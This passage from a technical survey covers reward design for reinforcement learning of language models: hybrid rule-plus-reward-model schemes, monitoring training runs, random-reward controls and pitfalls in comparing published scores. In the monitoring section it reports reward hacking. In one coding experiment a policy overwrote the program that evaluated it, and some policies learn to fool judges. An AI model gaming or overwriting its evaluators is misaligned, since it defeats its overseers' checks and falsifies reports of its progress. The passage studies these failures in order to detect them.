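| D: acute glomerulonephritis | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 (+1.04) | 0 (-0.58) | 0.05 (-0.48) |

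The sum gives the wrong diagnosis the largest advantage and discourages the reference answer. In general, a wrong answer beats a right one under a weighted sum whenever

$$(1-w)\,(s_{\text{wrong}} - s_{\text{right}}) > w$$

If reward-model scores lie between 0 and 1, any pass-fail weight $w$ above 0.5 prevents a failing response from outscoring a passing one. But many reward models have no fixed range, and even with $w = 0.9$, a failing response wins if its reward-model score is more than 9 points higher. Ranking responses within the passing and failing tiers prevents this at any score scale.

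### HERO: ranking within tiers

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, built a reward of this kind and called it HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization). It combines the Math-Verify rule with AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics that scores a response without seeing the reference answer. For each question, the software separates the responses that pass the rule from those that fail, then rescales the scores within each tier:

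$$\hat{r} = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha\,\dfrac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min} + \epsilon} & \text{if the rule rejects the answer} \\[2ex] (1-\beta) + 2\beta\,\dfrac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min} + \epsilon} & \text{if the rule accepts it} \end{cases}$$

Here $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores in the tier, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. For questions that the rule can check easily, $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$, so failures earn between -0.05 and 0.05 and passes earn between 0.95 and 1.05. The kidney table uses these values. For other training data, Tao and colleagues doubled both ranges.

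These limits constrain the reward model's influence only when a group contains both passes and failures. If all the responses fail, GRPO normalizes the tiny differences between their rewards to the usual scale, and the reward model's scores alone determine the update, whatever the value of $\alpha$.

HERO also gives more weight to questions on which the reward model's scores vary widely, which Tao and colleagues treat as a sign of difficulty. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores for one question and $\bar\sigma$ its running average, the weight is

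$$w(\sigma) = w_{\min} + \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{1 + e^{-k(\sigma - \bar\sigma)}}$$

The main text sets the minimum weight at 0.5 and the maximum at 2.0, while the appendix gives 0.4 and 3.0. The paper multiplies the reward by this weight, but a factor shared by a whole group cancels when standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. The weight can therefore affect training only if the software applies it to the advantages or skips that division. Removing the weight lowered accuracy from 62.0% to 60.8% on easily checked tests and from 73.2% to 69.4% on HardVerify-Math, the 250 problems that Xu and colleagues compiled for TinyV. Each HardVerify-Math figure has a standard error of about 3 points.

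### Results on easy, hard and mixed questions

Tao and colleagues took all their training questions from one mathematics collection. They called a question easy to check if the rule accepted a generated solution and hard to check if the rule rejected one. They trained on 2,000 easy-to-check questions, 2,000 hard-to-check ones, or 1,000 of each. The rule could check the answers in four test sets. For two others, including HardVerify-Math, a GPT model compared responses with reference answers. Each cell shows average accuracy, in percent, on those four sets and then on the other two.

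| Policy and training questions | Reward model alone | Rule alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, easy to check | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, hard to check | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |
| OctoThinker-8B, easy to check | 38.1 / 28.7 | 37.6 / 30.3 | 40.1 / 32.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B, hard to check | 35.4 / 30.9 | 34.6 / 27.8 | 41.0 / 34.6 |
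| OctoThinker-8B, mixed | 35.6 / 30.1 | 35.4 / 28.2 | 40.2 / 33.2 |

HERO came first in every row. Its largest lead for Qwen, 9.2 points over the rule on the hard tests, followed training on easy questions, where the rule was most reliable. The hard-to-check questions are the closest stand-in for medicine or law. After training on them, Qwen did only 1.7 and 2.8 points better with HERO than with the reward model alone. The rule alone left the policy slightly below its starting accuracy of 48.2% on the easy tests, because it rejected nearly everything. (The reward model's four individual scores on the easy tests are identical in the hard and mixed runs, which looks like a copying error.)

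Adding the two signals worked much worse. With weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the rule, the sum reached 57.6%, 58.7% and 55.9% on the easy tests, and between 60.2% and 61.4% on HardVerify-Math. The rule alone had reached 58.3% and 61.0%, so adding the reward model's score contributed almost nothing. Lambert and colleagues had similarly found that Tülu 3 did better with the check alone than with the check plus a reward model's score. However, Tao and colleagues don't give the scale of the scores in their sum. If they used raw scores, fluent wrong answers could have outscored correct ones even with a weight of 0.9 on the rule, and a sum with bounded scores might have done better.

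Most of HERO's benefit came from ranking the failed responses. Ranking only those gave 68.4% on HardVerify-Math, compared with 65.2% for ranking only the passing responses and 62.2% for ranking neither. A reward model ten times as large made little difference.

Training with the reward model alone was unstable when the data included hard-to-check questions. In runs on only those questions, the average reward-model score rose from below 5 to above 30 within 100 steps, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and almost to zero by step 150. With mixed questions, accuracy rose to about 80% and then fell just as far. Runs on easy-to-check questions stayed stable. Tao and colleagues note that the reward model was trained on checkable answers, so the hard-to-check questions were unlike its training data. The reward model's respectable scores in the table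 must come from checkpoints before the collapse or from different runs.

### What HERO inherits from its rule

All of this evidence comes from mathematics, and Tao and colleagues do not claim that HERO works for open-ended tasks. Its success in diagnosis would depend first on the check, because the reward model can't move a response from one tier to the other. In the kidney example, exact match puts the correct paraphrase B in the lower tier. Even with the highest possible score from the reward model, B would receive a reward of only 0.05, while A's clumsy answer gets 0.95.

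Tao and colleagues tested their rule on 750 responses to HardVerify-Math, and it accepted 68.4% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. In Huang and colleagues' tests, rules missed about half of the correct answers to general-science questions. HERO would have placed those missed answers among the failures.

The reward model can give those answers credit only when nothing in the group passes. If the group contains B, C and two copies of D, with the scores from the table, B gets an advantage of +0.37. That is better than no signal, but each copy of the wrong diagnosis gets +0.67 because the reward model scores it higher. A reward model that scored medical answers more accurately would reverse this order, so in a field where rules reject many right answers, the quality of the reward model matters far more than it did in mathematics.

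The obvious fix is to replace the rule with a model grader that is given the reference answer. If a competent grader accepts A and B, HERO's advantages become +0.90 for A, +1.09 for B, -1.09 for C and -0.90 for D. But HERO also prevents the reward model from overriding the grader's mistakes. If the grader wrongly accepted an empty phrase, HERO would place it in the upper tier and give it a reward of at least 0.95, however low the reward model scored it.

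Tao and colleagues didn't test that combination, but they compared HERO with pass-fail rewards from model graders. When the training data included hard-to-check questions, HERO scored only 0.8 to 2.0 points higher than pass-fail rewards from a prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A hospital that already has a good grader might therefore gain little from HERO, and would first need a medical reward model or rubric to supply the second score.

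### A second signal only when every response fails

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) opens its gate in the opposite situation, when every response in a group fails. Training then uses a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning. If a group contains both passes and failures, training follows the rule alone. Groups with no passes were common. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy earned no reward on 45.6% of the MATH training problems, and one pass of GRPO training lowered this only to 39.9%.

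Instead of giving the whole response one score, VeriGate credits each step with its own score and those of all later steps. If step $k$ of response $i$ scores $r_{i,k}$ and the response has $S_i$ steps, the total and the advantage for step $j$ are

$$R_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{R_{i,j} - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation over all steps in the group. An early step thus earns credit for leading to good later ones.

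If step scores lie between 0 and 1, the formula can favor long responses over better short ones. A four-step response whose steps each score 0.9 has totals of 3.6, 2.7, 1.8 and 0.9, while a ten-step response whose steps each score 0.5 starts at 5.0. The opening of the longer, weaker response is therefore reinforced more, and closing steps tend to be reinforced less however good they are. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the policy can't gain by raising every total in a group equally, but it could still gain by padding responses with extra steps.

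They trained on mathematics and tested on six mathematics benchmarks. The averages below are for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy.

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO with the rule | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO, a variant with corrected scaling, with the rule | 26.6% |
| Step scores multiplied into one reward, always on | 10.0% |
| Step scores multiplied into one reward, gated | 26.7% |
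| VeriGate without its gate | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

The gate made the largest difference. A step scorer that ruined training when it was always on became mildly useful when it was used only on groups the rule had failed. VeriGate's gain over plain GRPO was 3.0 points for the smaller policy and 1.6 points for the 7-billion-parameter policy. Dr. GRPO achieved more than half of the smaller policy's gain without a step scorer. The paper's headline gains of about 20% and 12% are averages of relative improvements, so a rise from 15.1% to 27.7% on one competition set counts as 84%.

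Outside mathematics, VeriGate's gate would often open because a matching rule had rejected correct paraphrases. When no answer in a group passes, VeriGate sends the group to the step scorer as if every answer were wrong. The scorer might still reward the right reasoning, but it has weaknesses of its own. Gupta and Joshi cite a policy that was trained against a process reward model and lost 43% of its reward gain when its responses were rephrased, so much of the gain had come from style.

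Step scorers seem safer when they err on the strict side. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained policies on artificial access-control tasks in which a program can judge the reasoning exactly. The policies exploited overly generous scorers, whereas overly strict ones only weakened the training signal. The largest policy had only 4 billion parameters, but the result agrees with the planted-error experiments in arithmetic, where undeserved passes did the most damage.

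### Adding outside checks to label-free rewards

Hybrid rewards can also supply some of the outside evidence that label-free training lacks. A developer can check the answer that wins the majority vote, give checked responses more weight in the vote, or obtain true labels for some questions.

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) checks only the most common answer among the policy's eight responses, so each question needs just one check. An automated system translates the problem and that answer into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and looks for a proof. If it finds one, the responses with that answer earn 1 and the others earn 0.

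If it finds no proof, the answer may be wrong, or the translation or the search may have failed. JURY-RL then uses a fallback called ResZero, which withdraws support from the majority answer and compares the remaining responses with each other. Let $m$ be the majority's share of the group. For a response outside the majority, let $z_i$ be the share of the other minority responses that agree with it, and let $\bar z$ be the average of $z_i$ over the minority. The rewards are

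$$r_i = \begin{cases} -\kappa m + \kappa m^2 & \text{for the majority answer} \\ m\,(z_i - \bar z) + \kappa m^2 & \text{for any other answer} \end{cases}$$

with $\kappa = 0.01$. Suppose five of eight responses agree, two others share a second answer and the last one stands alone. The majority responses get a reward of -0.002, the two runners-up +0.108 each and the loner -0.204. After GRPO's scaling, the advantages are -0.03, +1.20 and -2.26. The fallback leaves the unproved majority almost untouched and promotes the second most popular answer, for which there is no proof either.

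Chen and colleagues trained three small models on MATH without using the labels. The table shows average scores over nine benchmarks in mathematics, code, instruction following and general knowledge.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |
| Plain majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Proof, otherwise ResZero | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
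| Proof, otherwise nothing | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Proof, otherwise majority vote | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |

JURY-RL performed about as well as true labels. Chen and colleagues read the last row as evidence that rewarding an unproved majority speeds up collapse. But if the majority answer earns 1 whether or not a proof succeeds, the proof has no effect and the reward is identical to a plain majority vote. Yet the rows for these two rewards differ by as much as 7 points. Either the software did something that the formula leaves out, or two runs with the same reward can differ by more than most of the gaps in the table. For the 7-billion-parameter model, for example, ResZero's lead over giving no reward was only 0.7 points.

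A Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct. On the training problems, 15.5% of the answers that the Lean system accepted were wrong, compared with 24.1% for a language model judge. Lean establishes that a formal statement is true, but that statement may differ from the original problem because of a translation error. Diagnosis has no equivalent of Lean, but JURY-RL's method of using votes to choose one candidate for an expensive check, such as an expert's opinion, could still carry over.

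*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* checks every response instead. A language model turns the response's calculations into a short Python program, runs it and compares the output with the response's answer. A response that passes gets $\omega$ votes and any other gets one, so the label becomes

$$\tilde{y} = \arg\max_a \sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}\{a_i = a\}, \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} \omega & \text{if the program confirms the answer} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

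With $\omega = 3$, two confirmed responses would outvote five unconfirmed ones. Across five models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, the weighted vote raised average scores on three mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 to 2.9 points over TTRL's plain vote. On MATH-500, the gain for one model grew from 0.2 points on the easiest problems to 2.0 on the hardest, where popular wrong answers are more common. The method also extends to logic puzzles, with a solver in place of Python. In medicine, it could check a drug dose calculated from a patient's weight, but not whether the patient needs the drug.

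Buying labels works in any subject that has experts. *When Self-Belief Misleads* first shows why some labels are worth more than others. When the researchers removed the questions with wrong majority answers, training on the rest stayed stable, so those errors were the main cause of collapse. To measure how much harm a wrong majority does, they compare the group's advantages under the true label, $A$, with those under the majority label, $\tilde A$:

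$$\text{gap} = \lVert A - \tilde{A} \rVert_2$$

Suppose three of four responses name glomerulonephritis and the fourth gives the correct diagnosis. The majority label gives each wrong response +0.58 and the right one -1.73. The true label reverses these signs, so the gap between the two labels' signals is 4, the largest possible for four responses. If the fourth response were also wrong, the true label would give no signal and the gap would be 2. A true label is therefore most useful when the policy sometimes finds the right answer but most of its responses usually agree on a wrong one.

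Calculating the gap requires the true label, so the researchers train two small classifiers to estimate the gap from the spread of answers, the response lengths and the policy's internal activations. One classifier predicts whether the majority is right, and the other predicts the gap for questions where the majority is probably wrong. The researchers then use the majority label where it looks reliable, obtain the true label where the predicted gap is largest, and skip the remaining questions.

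With true labels for 20% of the questions, this method beat TTRL on mathematics and logic for several models and came much closer to the results of training with all the labels. In a preliminary test, choosing questions by their actual gap prevented collapse, but choosing them at random did not. At 20%, the hospital's experts would have to diagnose about two thousand of its ten thousand undiagnosed cases. They would have to do so during training, because the choice of cases depends on what the policy currently gets wrong.

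### Different rewards for different questions

Many developers want one model to handle several kinds of task. The hospital might use a model grader for diagnoses, a rubric for treatment plans and a reward model for letters to patients. Routing gives each question the reward that suits it, but it takes experiments to find out whether a separate check for the checkable questions is worth having.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where and What to Reward?* by varying the questions and the reward separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on 5,000 prompts from MATH, from WebInstruct (questions in several subjects) or from a collection of open-ended chat requests. A matching rule scored mathematical answers, and General-Reasoner's grader scored WebInstruct answers. An 8-billion-parameter reward model that never saw a reference answer could also score any response instead. AlpacaEval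 and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge model prefers the policy's answers when the requests are open-ended.

| Training prompts and reward | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 43.4 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, rule | 79.8 | 43.4 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 49.0 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| WebInstruct, grader | 77.6 | 38.9 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
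| WebInstruct, reward model | 78.6 | 45.5 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 49.0 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, routed | 81.0 | 46.5 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model for both | 78.6 | 49.0 | 54.0 | 76.6 |

Training on chat requests alone improved mathematics about as much as training on mathematics with an exact check. Rewarding only correct final answers, however, led to much lower scores on open-ended tasks. Routing scored 2.4 points higher on MATH-500 than using the reward model for everything, but 7.5 points lower on AlpacaEval.

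Part of that loss may come from scaling. Yin and colleagues divided the reward model's scores by 20 in the routed runs to bring them closer to the rule's scores of 0 and 1. PPO, unlike GRPO, doesn't rescale rewards for each question, so this divisor helps determine how much each half of the data affects training.

The reward model's success here seems to contradict the crashes Tao and colleagues reported. The two studies used different reward models, and Yin and colleagues' runs lasted only 60 iterations, so the policy may not have trained long enough to exploit the reward model's weaknesses. The open-ended results also depend on the judge. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced the original judge, the policy trained on chat still ranked first, but its AlpacaEval lead over the policies trained with the rule or the grader shrank from 26–31 points to 10–13. None of the benchmarks measures whether a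 fluent answer about a patient is safe.

A developer can also apply the rewards one after the other. Training on mathematics with the rule and then on chat with the reward model gave 83.2% on MATH-500 and 80.3% on Arena-Hard. Both scores were better than those from mixing the prompts in one run, though each stage used a full training budget. In the opposite order, the mathematics stage lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2% to 52.2%. *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid* uses a schedule to move gradually between pass-fail and continuous rewards during a single run. It reports faster and more stable training than either kind alone, but only for Qwen3-4B on grade-school mathematics.

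Large-scale training already uses routing. DeepSeek-R1's final stage used rule-based rewards for reasoning and preference-based rewards for general requests. StepFun uses a more elaborate system for Step 3.5 Flash, its open-weight model with 196 billion parameters. Programs check logic, code and instruction following, while model graders check answers in science and engineering. In a test on an internal model, these graders beat Math-Verify by an average of 2.0% over 450 training steps.

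For requests without a checkable answer, StepFun's reward model reasons about whether a response beats a fixed comparison response, and its confidence that the response is better becomes the reward. A length penalty lowers the reward for long responses. Responses with invented citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language get zero, so this part of the system also has a gate. StepFun trains the reward model with a check that lowers the model's own reward when it picks the better response for bad reasons. Adding this check improved every benchmark by 0.5% to 3% in a 200-step test.

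A judge marks research reports against a rubric, rating each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or unsatisfied. StepFun found that "partly satisfied" often didn't match experts' preferences, so it converts the three marks into pass or fail before training. It reports that this gives a clearer signal and aligns the policy with the experts faster.

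## Monitoring a run and judging whether the gain is real

A hybrid reward makes a training log harder to interpret, because the total can rise when only one of its parts does. Even with a single reward, the log shows only the policy's score from the grader used in training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes runs that replaced increasing shares of the reference answers with the model's own most frequent mistakes. On mathematics, Llama's reward curves looked nearly the same at every level of corruption, although its accuracy was lower once half or more of the answers were wrong. A developer therefore needs a second measurement that is not used in training.

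### A second score during training

The simplest check is to set aside a few hundred questions with expert-confirmed answers and audit the policy on them every 25 steps or so. In each audit, the training grader and an independent one score the same responses. The independent grader should come from a different model family, and people should grade some of the responses too, since some policies learn to fool judges they never trained against. With 200 responses per audit and accuracy near 60%, a difference between two audits has to reach about ten points to be distinguishable from chance, so the trend over several audits matters more than any single drop.

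Gupta and Joshi collect cases in which the two scores diverged. In one run with majority-vote rewards, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. When a process reward model supplied the whole reward, a small policy's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71% to 31%. In a less serious case, the leaky unit tests mentioned earlier inflated the training reward by 8.4 points with almost no effect on held-out accuracy. A steady gap means the reward overstates progress, while falling independent scores are a reason to stop and go back to an earlier checkpoint.

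A policy that passes one audit can still learn to hack its reward later. In a coding experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the policy could overwrite the program that evaluated it. Its early attempts to do so failed and became rarer, but it later tried again and succeeded. By the end, 99.9% of one model's responses were hacks, and it solved 1.2% of the problems.

### Cheaper warning signs

Software can record several other quantities at every step with little extra computation: response length, reasoning length, the amount of repeated text, the share of responses with a final answer, and the share of groups in which every response gets the same reward. It should split that last share into groups where every response passes and groups where every response fails. With soft rewards, it can count groups whose rewards barely differ.

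| Warning sign | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises while the independent score stalls or falls | The policy is exploiting the grader or gaps in the rubric | Passes that the independent grader rejects, for a shared phrase or format |
| Reward jumps within a few dozen steps | The policy has learned the answer format or found a trigger | Responses from just before and just after the jump |
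| Responses keep getting longer | The reward favours length, or the rubric mostly rewards inclusion | Correlation between reward and length within each question |
| Responses shrink to almost nothing | The grader accepts empty answers, or the reward is a whole-sequence probability | The shortest responses that pass |
| Reasoning disappears but answers stay long | A reference-probability reward with long reference answers | Accuracy with and without reasoning |
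| Text repeats | A confidence reward averaged over tokens | The highest-scoring responses |
| More groups pass entirely | The questions have become easy, or the grader accepts nearly everything | Independent grades for those groups |
| More groups fail entirely | The questions are too hard, or extraction or the reference answer is wrong | Expert marks for a sample of failures |
| Fewer responses contain an answer | The length limit cuts responses off, or a missing answer costs no more than a wrong one | Unfinished responses |

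*RLPR* includes a useful test for length bias, which measures the rank correlation between reward and response length for each question. The correlation averaged -0.06 and was significant at the 5% level for only 8% of questions, not much more than chance would produce. The researchers ran this test on responses from another model, so a developer would need to repeat it as the policy learns what earns reward.

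Many developers also watch the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its outputs are. *DARL* treats higher entropy as a sign of healthy exploration. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy could improve whether entropy rose or fell, and that low entropy sometimes accompanied a poor policy. Entropy can help explain a problem found through another measurement, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to stop or trust a run.

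### Tests after training

The developer should choose the checkpoint using the audit questions, then test it once on separate questions written after the starting model's training data was collected. For the hospital, these could be recent, unpublished cases. The grader for this final test must be one that did not supply the reward. To support a claim about the reward design rather than one model, the developer has to repeat the training with a starting model from another family.

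Per-subject results matter because an average can hide a loss. Gupta and Joshi cite a small Llama model whose score on ARC-C, a science exam outside its training task, fell from 73.9% to 43.9% after training with noisy rewards. They also report a study of majority-vote training in which three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and newly learned only 0.7%, while their average single-try accuracy stayed flat or rose.

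This is possible because a policy can become more reliable on some questions while it stops solving others. The usual way to detect it is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. If $c$ of $n$ responses to a question are correct, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 correct responses out of 16, pass@1 is 12.5% and pass@8 is 77%. The developer then averages over all questions.

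Suppose that before training, the policy diagnoses each of ten cases correctly 30% of the time. After training, it is right 90% of the time on five of the cases and never on the other five.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 30% | 45% |
| Pass@8 | 94% | 50% |

A doctor who sees one answer benefits on average, but not with patients like those in the five lost cases. Further training is unlikely to recover those cases. Zhu and Kang's policies, which were trained on wrong labels, narrowed in a similar way.

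Pass@k can overstate a policy's ability outside mathematics. On a multiple-choice test with four options, blind guessing gives a pass@16 of 99%. With free-form answers, each of the $k$ samples is another chance for the grader to accept a wrong answer. If it accepts 5% of wrong answers at random, a question that the policy can never solve has an apparent pass@16 of 56%. For diagnoses, a small $k$ and a strict grader are safer.

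### When random rewards worked

Even a genuine rise on a standard benchmark may have little to do with the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems and varied only the rule for giving a reward of 1. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward | What earns 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | The correct answer | +29.1 points |
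| Majority vote | The starting model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| Incorrect labels | A common answer known to be wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | Winning a coin toss | +21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside a box | +13.8 |

A coin-toss reward accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so $J = 0$ on the index used earlier for grading errors, and the theory predicts no progress on average. The many correct answers that happen to be rewarded don't change this, because GRPO compares each response with its group and gives just as many correct answers a negative advantage.

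Random rewards rarely helped other model families, such as Llama and OLMo2, whose scores mostly stayed flat or fell. The gains also depended on the age of the test. On AIME 2024, true labels added 15.3 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score and random rewards added 10.2. On AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the models' training data, true labels had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between -0.4 and +4.5 points.

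The low starting score is part of the explanation. According to *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a web page by the same researchers, a meaningless prompt raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, almost as much as training with random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claimed improvement in reasoning should at least beat what a few worked examples in the prompt can achieve without training.

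### Three explanations

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to GRPO's limit on the size of an update, called clipping, which amplifies habits from pretraining. Let $\rho$ be a token's new probability divided by its old one. GRPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

so a positive advantage stops pushing the token up once $\rho$ exceeds $1+\epsilon$, and a negative one stops pushing it down once $\rho$ drops below $1-\epsilon$. With random advantages, the pushes cancel inside these limits. Above the upper limit only downward pushes remain, and below the lower limit only upward ones. If $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token that starts at 0.50 has limits of 0.40 and 0.60. For one that starts at 0.85 they are 0.68 and 1.02, and no probability can reach 1.02. Clipping can therefore only push the likely token up.

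Qwen2.5-Math-7B benefited from writing Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 responses contained code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 35.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share containing code to 95.6%. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4%, but the same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, the gain from random rewards did not reliably appear, though results varied widely between random seeds.

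Chen and colleagues object that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in this model, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction. This size comparison isn't decisive, because the unclipped part averages out over many updates while the correction may not. If the correction always pointed the same way, its total effect would overtake that of a random drift 17 times its size after about $17^2 \approx 290$ updates, and the original runs lasted 300 steps. Their stronger objection is that, in their own runs, the policy often improved without clipping and could decline with it.

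The contamination explanation comes from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers suspected that the benchmark questions were in Qwen's pretraining data, so they gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, neither model completed any problem word for word.

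Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on randomly generated arithmetic, which it could not have memorised. Their accurate reward was a soft one, based on distance from the right number, because exact matches with long decimals were too rare to learn from. It produced steady gains, while random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the policy. This is strong evidence that random rewards don't teach arithmetic, but weaker evidence that memory explains all of the MATH-500 gain, since a habit or prompt format that helps on competition problems may not help with long sums.

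Chen and colleagues instead emphasise the strength of the starting model. In their experiments, random rewards also improved a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not achieve similar gains. They model a group of $G$ responses, $n_c$ of them correct, and calculate how much of the advantage that true labels would give the correct responses is lost under random rewards. The average loss is

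$$\frac{n_c\,(G-n_c)}{G}$$

The average loss shrinks as $n_c$ rises above half the group, which fits their finding that stronger models had steadier accuracy curves. But true labels would give the correct responses a total of exactly $n_c(G-n_c)/G$, so random rewards lose that entire signal on average. The formula can explain why random rewards do less damage to a strong model, but not why they improve it. The Llama result doesn't rule out contamination either, because Chen and colleagues note that both its base model and its teacher show signs of it on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues did see the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model improve with random rewards, though more slowly.

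Later work mostly confirms that the starting model and the task matter. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two OLMo-2 checkpoints changed by different amounts after training on the same responses with the same random rewards. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that such rewards helped a Llama model on only two kinds of task. Gupta and Joshi consider the mechanism unresolved. The explanations aren't exclusive, since a model could learn the answer format, use a familiar method more often and recall some answers in the same run.

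### Random rewards as a control

A developer can train a second copy of the model with random rewards, using the same questions, prompt and settings. This control shows how much improvement comes without any information about correctness, even if the mechanism is unknown. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, true labels beat the control by 7.7 points and majority votes beat it by 5.7. Those differences are a better measure of the rewards' effect than the total gains of 29.1 and 27.1 points.

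For a soft or rubric reward, a better control is shuffling the scores within each group. This preserves their spread, and therefore the size of GRPO's updates, but breaks their connection to the responses. A second control, rewarding only the answer format, shows how much of the gain comes from readable answers. Both controls need several random seeds, because a single random-reward run can drift a long way by chance. They also take as much compute as the runs they check, apart from the grading, so it makes sense to start with the baseline that needs the least, a good prompt for the untrained model.

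### Why published scores don't rank reward designs

The evaluation grader makes errors too. Like the pass rate during training, a published score is $a + Jc$, where $c$ is the policy's true accuracy, $a$ is the grader's false positive rate, and $J$ is its true positive rate minus $a$. The scores would still rank policies correctly if the grader's error rates were the same for every policy, but training changes how policies word their answers, which can change those rates.

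A matching rule can score the worse of two policies higher. Suppose one policy is right 50% of the time and usually uses the reference wording, so the rule recognises 90% of its correct answers. Another is right 60% of the time but words its answers differently, so the rule recognises only half of its correct ones. The rule would give them 45% and 30%, while a perfect grader would give them 50% and 60%. VeriFree trains towards the exact reference wording, so a strict rule would probably favour a policy trained with it over one trained with a reward that tolerates paraphrases.

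The published comparisons of VeriFree and RLPR show how hard such effects are to trace. VeriFree's developers had released results only for Qwen3 models, so *RLPR* reran the method on Qwen2.5-7B. It graded most answers with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and those on harder benchmarks with GPT-4.1. *DARL* reports using a larger grader, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, for the same benchmarks, yet its scores for VeriFree and RLPR on Qwen2.5-7B match *RLPR*'s to the decimal on all six shared benchmarks. New samples and a different grader would almost certainly have changed some digits, so *DARL* probably copied the older scores. If so, its average lead of 1.3 points over RLPR was calculated from scores given by different graders.

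Averages can also mislead when papers use different benchmarks. RLPR averages 53.6% in its own paper and 50.0% in *DARL*, but only because *DARL* leaves out a benchmark on which RLPR scored 75.5%. Gupta and Joshi cite these two papers as evidence that scores depend on the grader. The warning is sound, but the results on the benchmarks both papers use don't demonstrate it.

The choice of benchmarks can reverse the ranking of two methods. RLPR beats VeriFree by 4.5 points on the six reasoning benchmarks in *DARL*, while VeriFree beats RLPR by 6.6 points on seven benchmarks of logic, code and writing. The table for those seven benchmarks also lists identical scores for General-Reasoner and an untrained Llama model on five of them, which looks like a copying error.

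Some score discrepancies have causes other than grading. VeriFree's two published MMLU-Pro scores with Qwen3-4B differ by nearly five points, and because the questions are multiple choice, the training runs probably differed. Sampling adds more uncertainty. RLPR used 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, so each score has a standard error of roughly 1 to 1.5 points, which is larger than RLPR's lead over General-Reasoner on that test.

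Ranking reward designs fairly requires new training runs that use the same starting model, questions and budget, with one grader for all the resulting answers. When retraining is too expensive, regrading saved responses with a common grader at least removes the error caused by differences between graders. Few developers publish the responses needed to do this.

### What to report

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol that covers most of these problems.

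| Area | What developers should report |
|---|---|
| Grader | Exact version, extraction settings and output limit, with the evaluation grader listed separately |
| Grading errors | False positive and false negative rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, whether the errors are random or systematic, and the results of attempts to fool a model grader |
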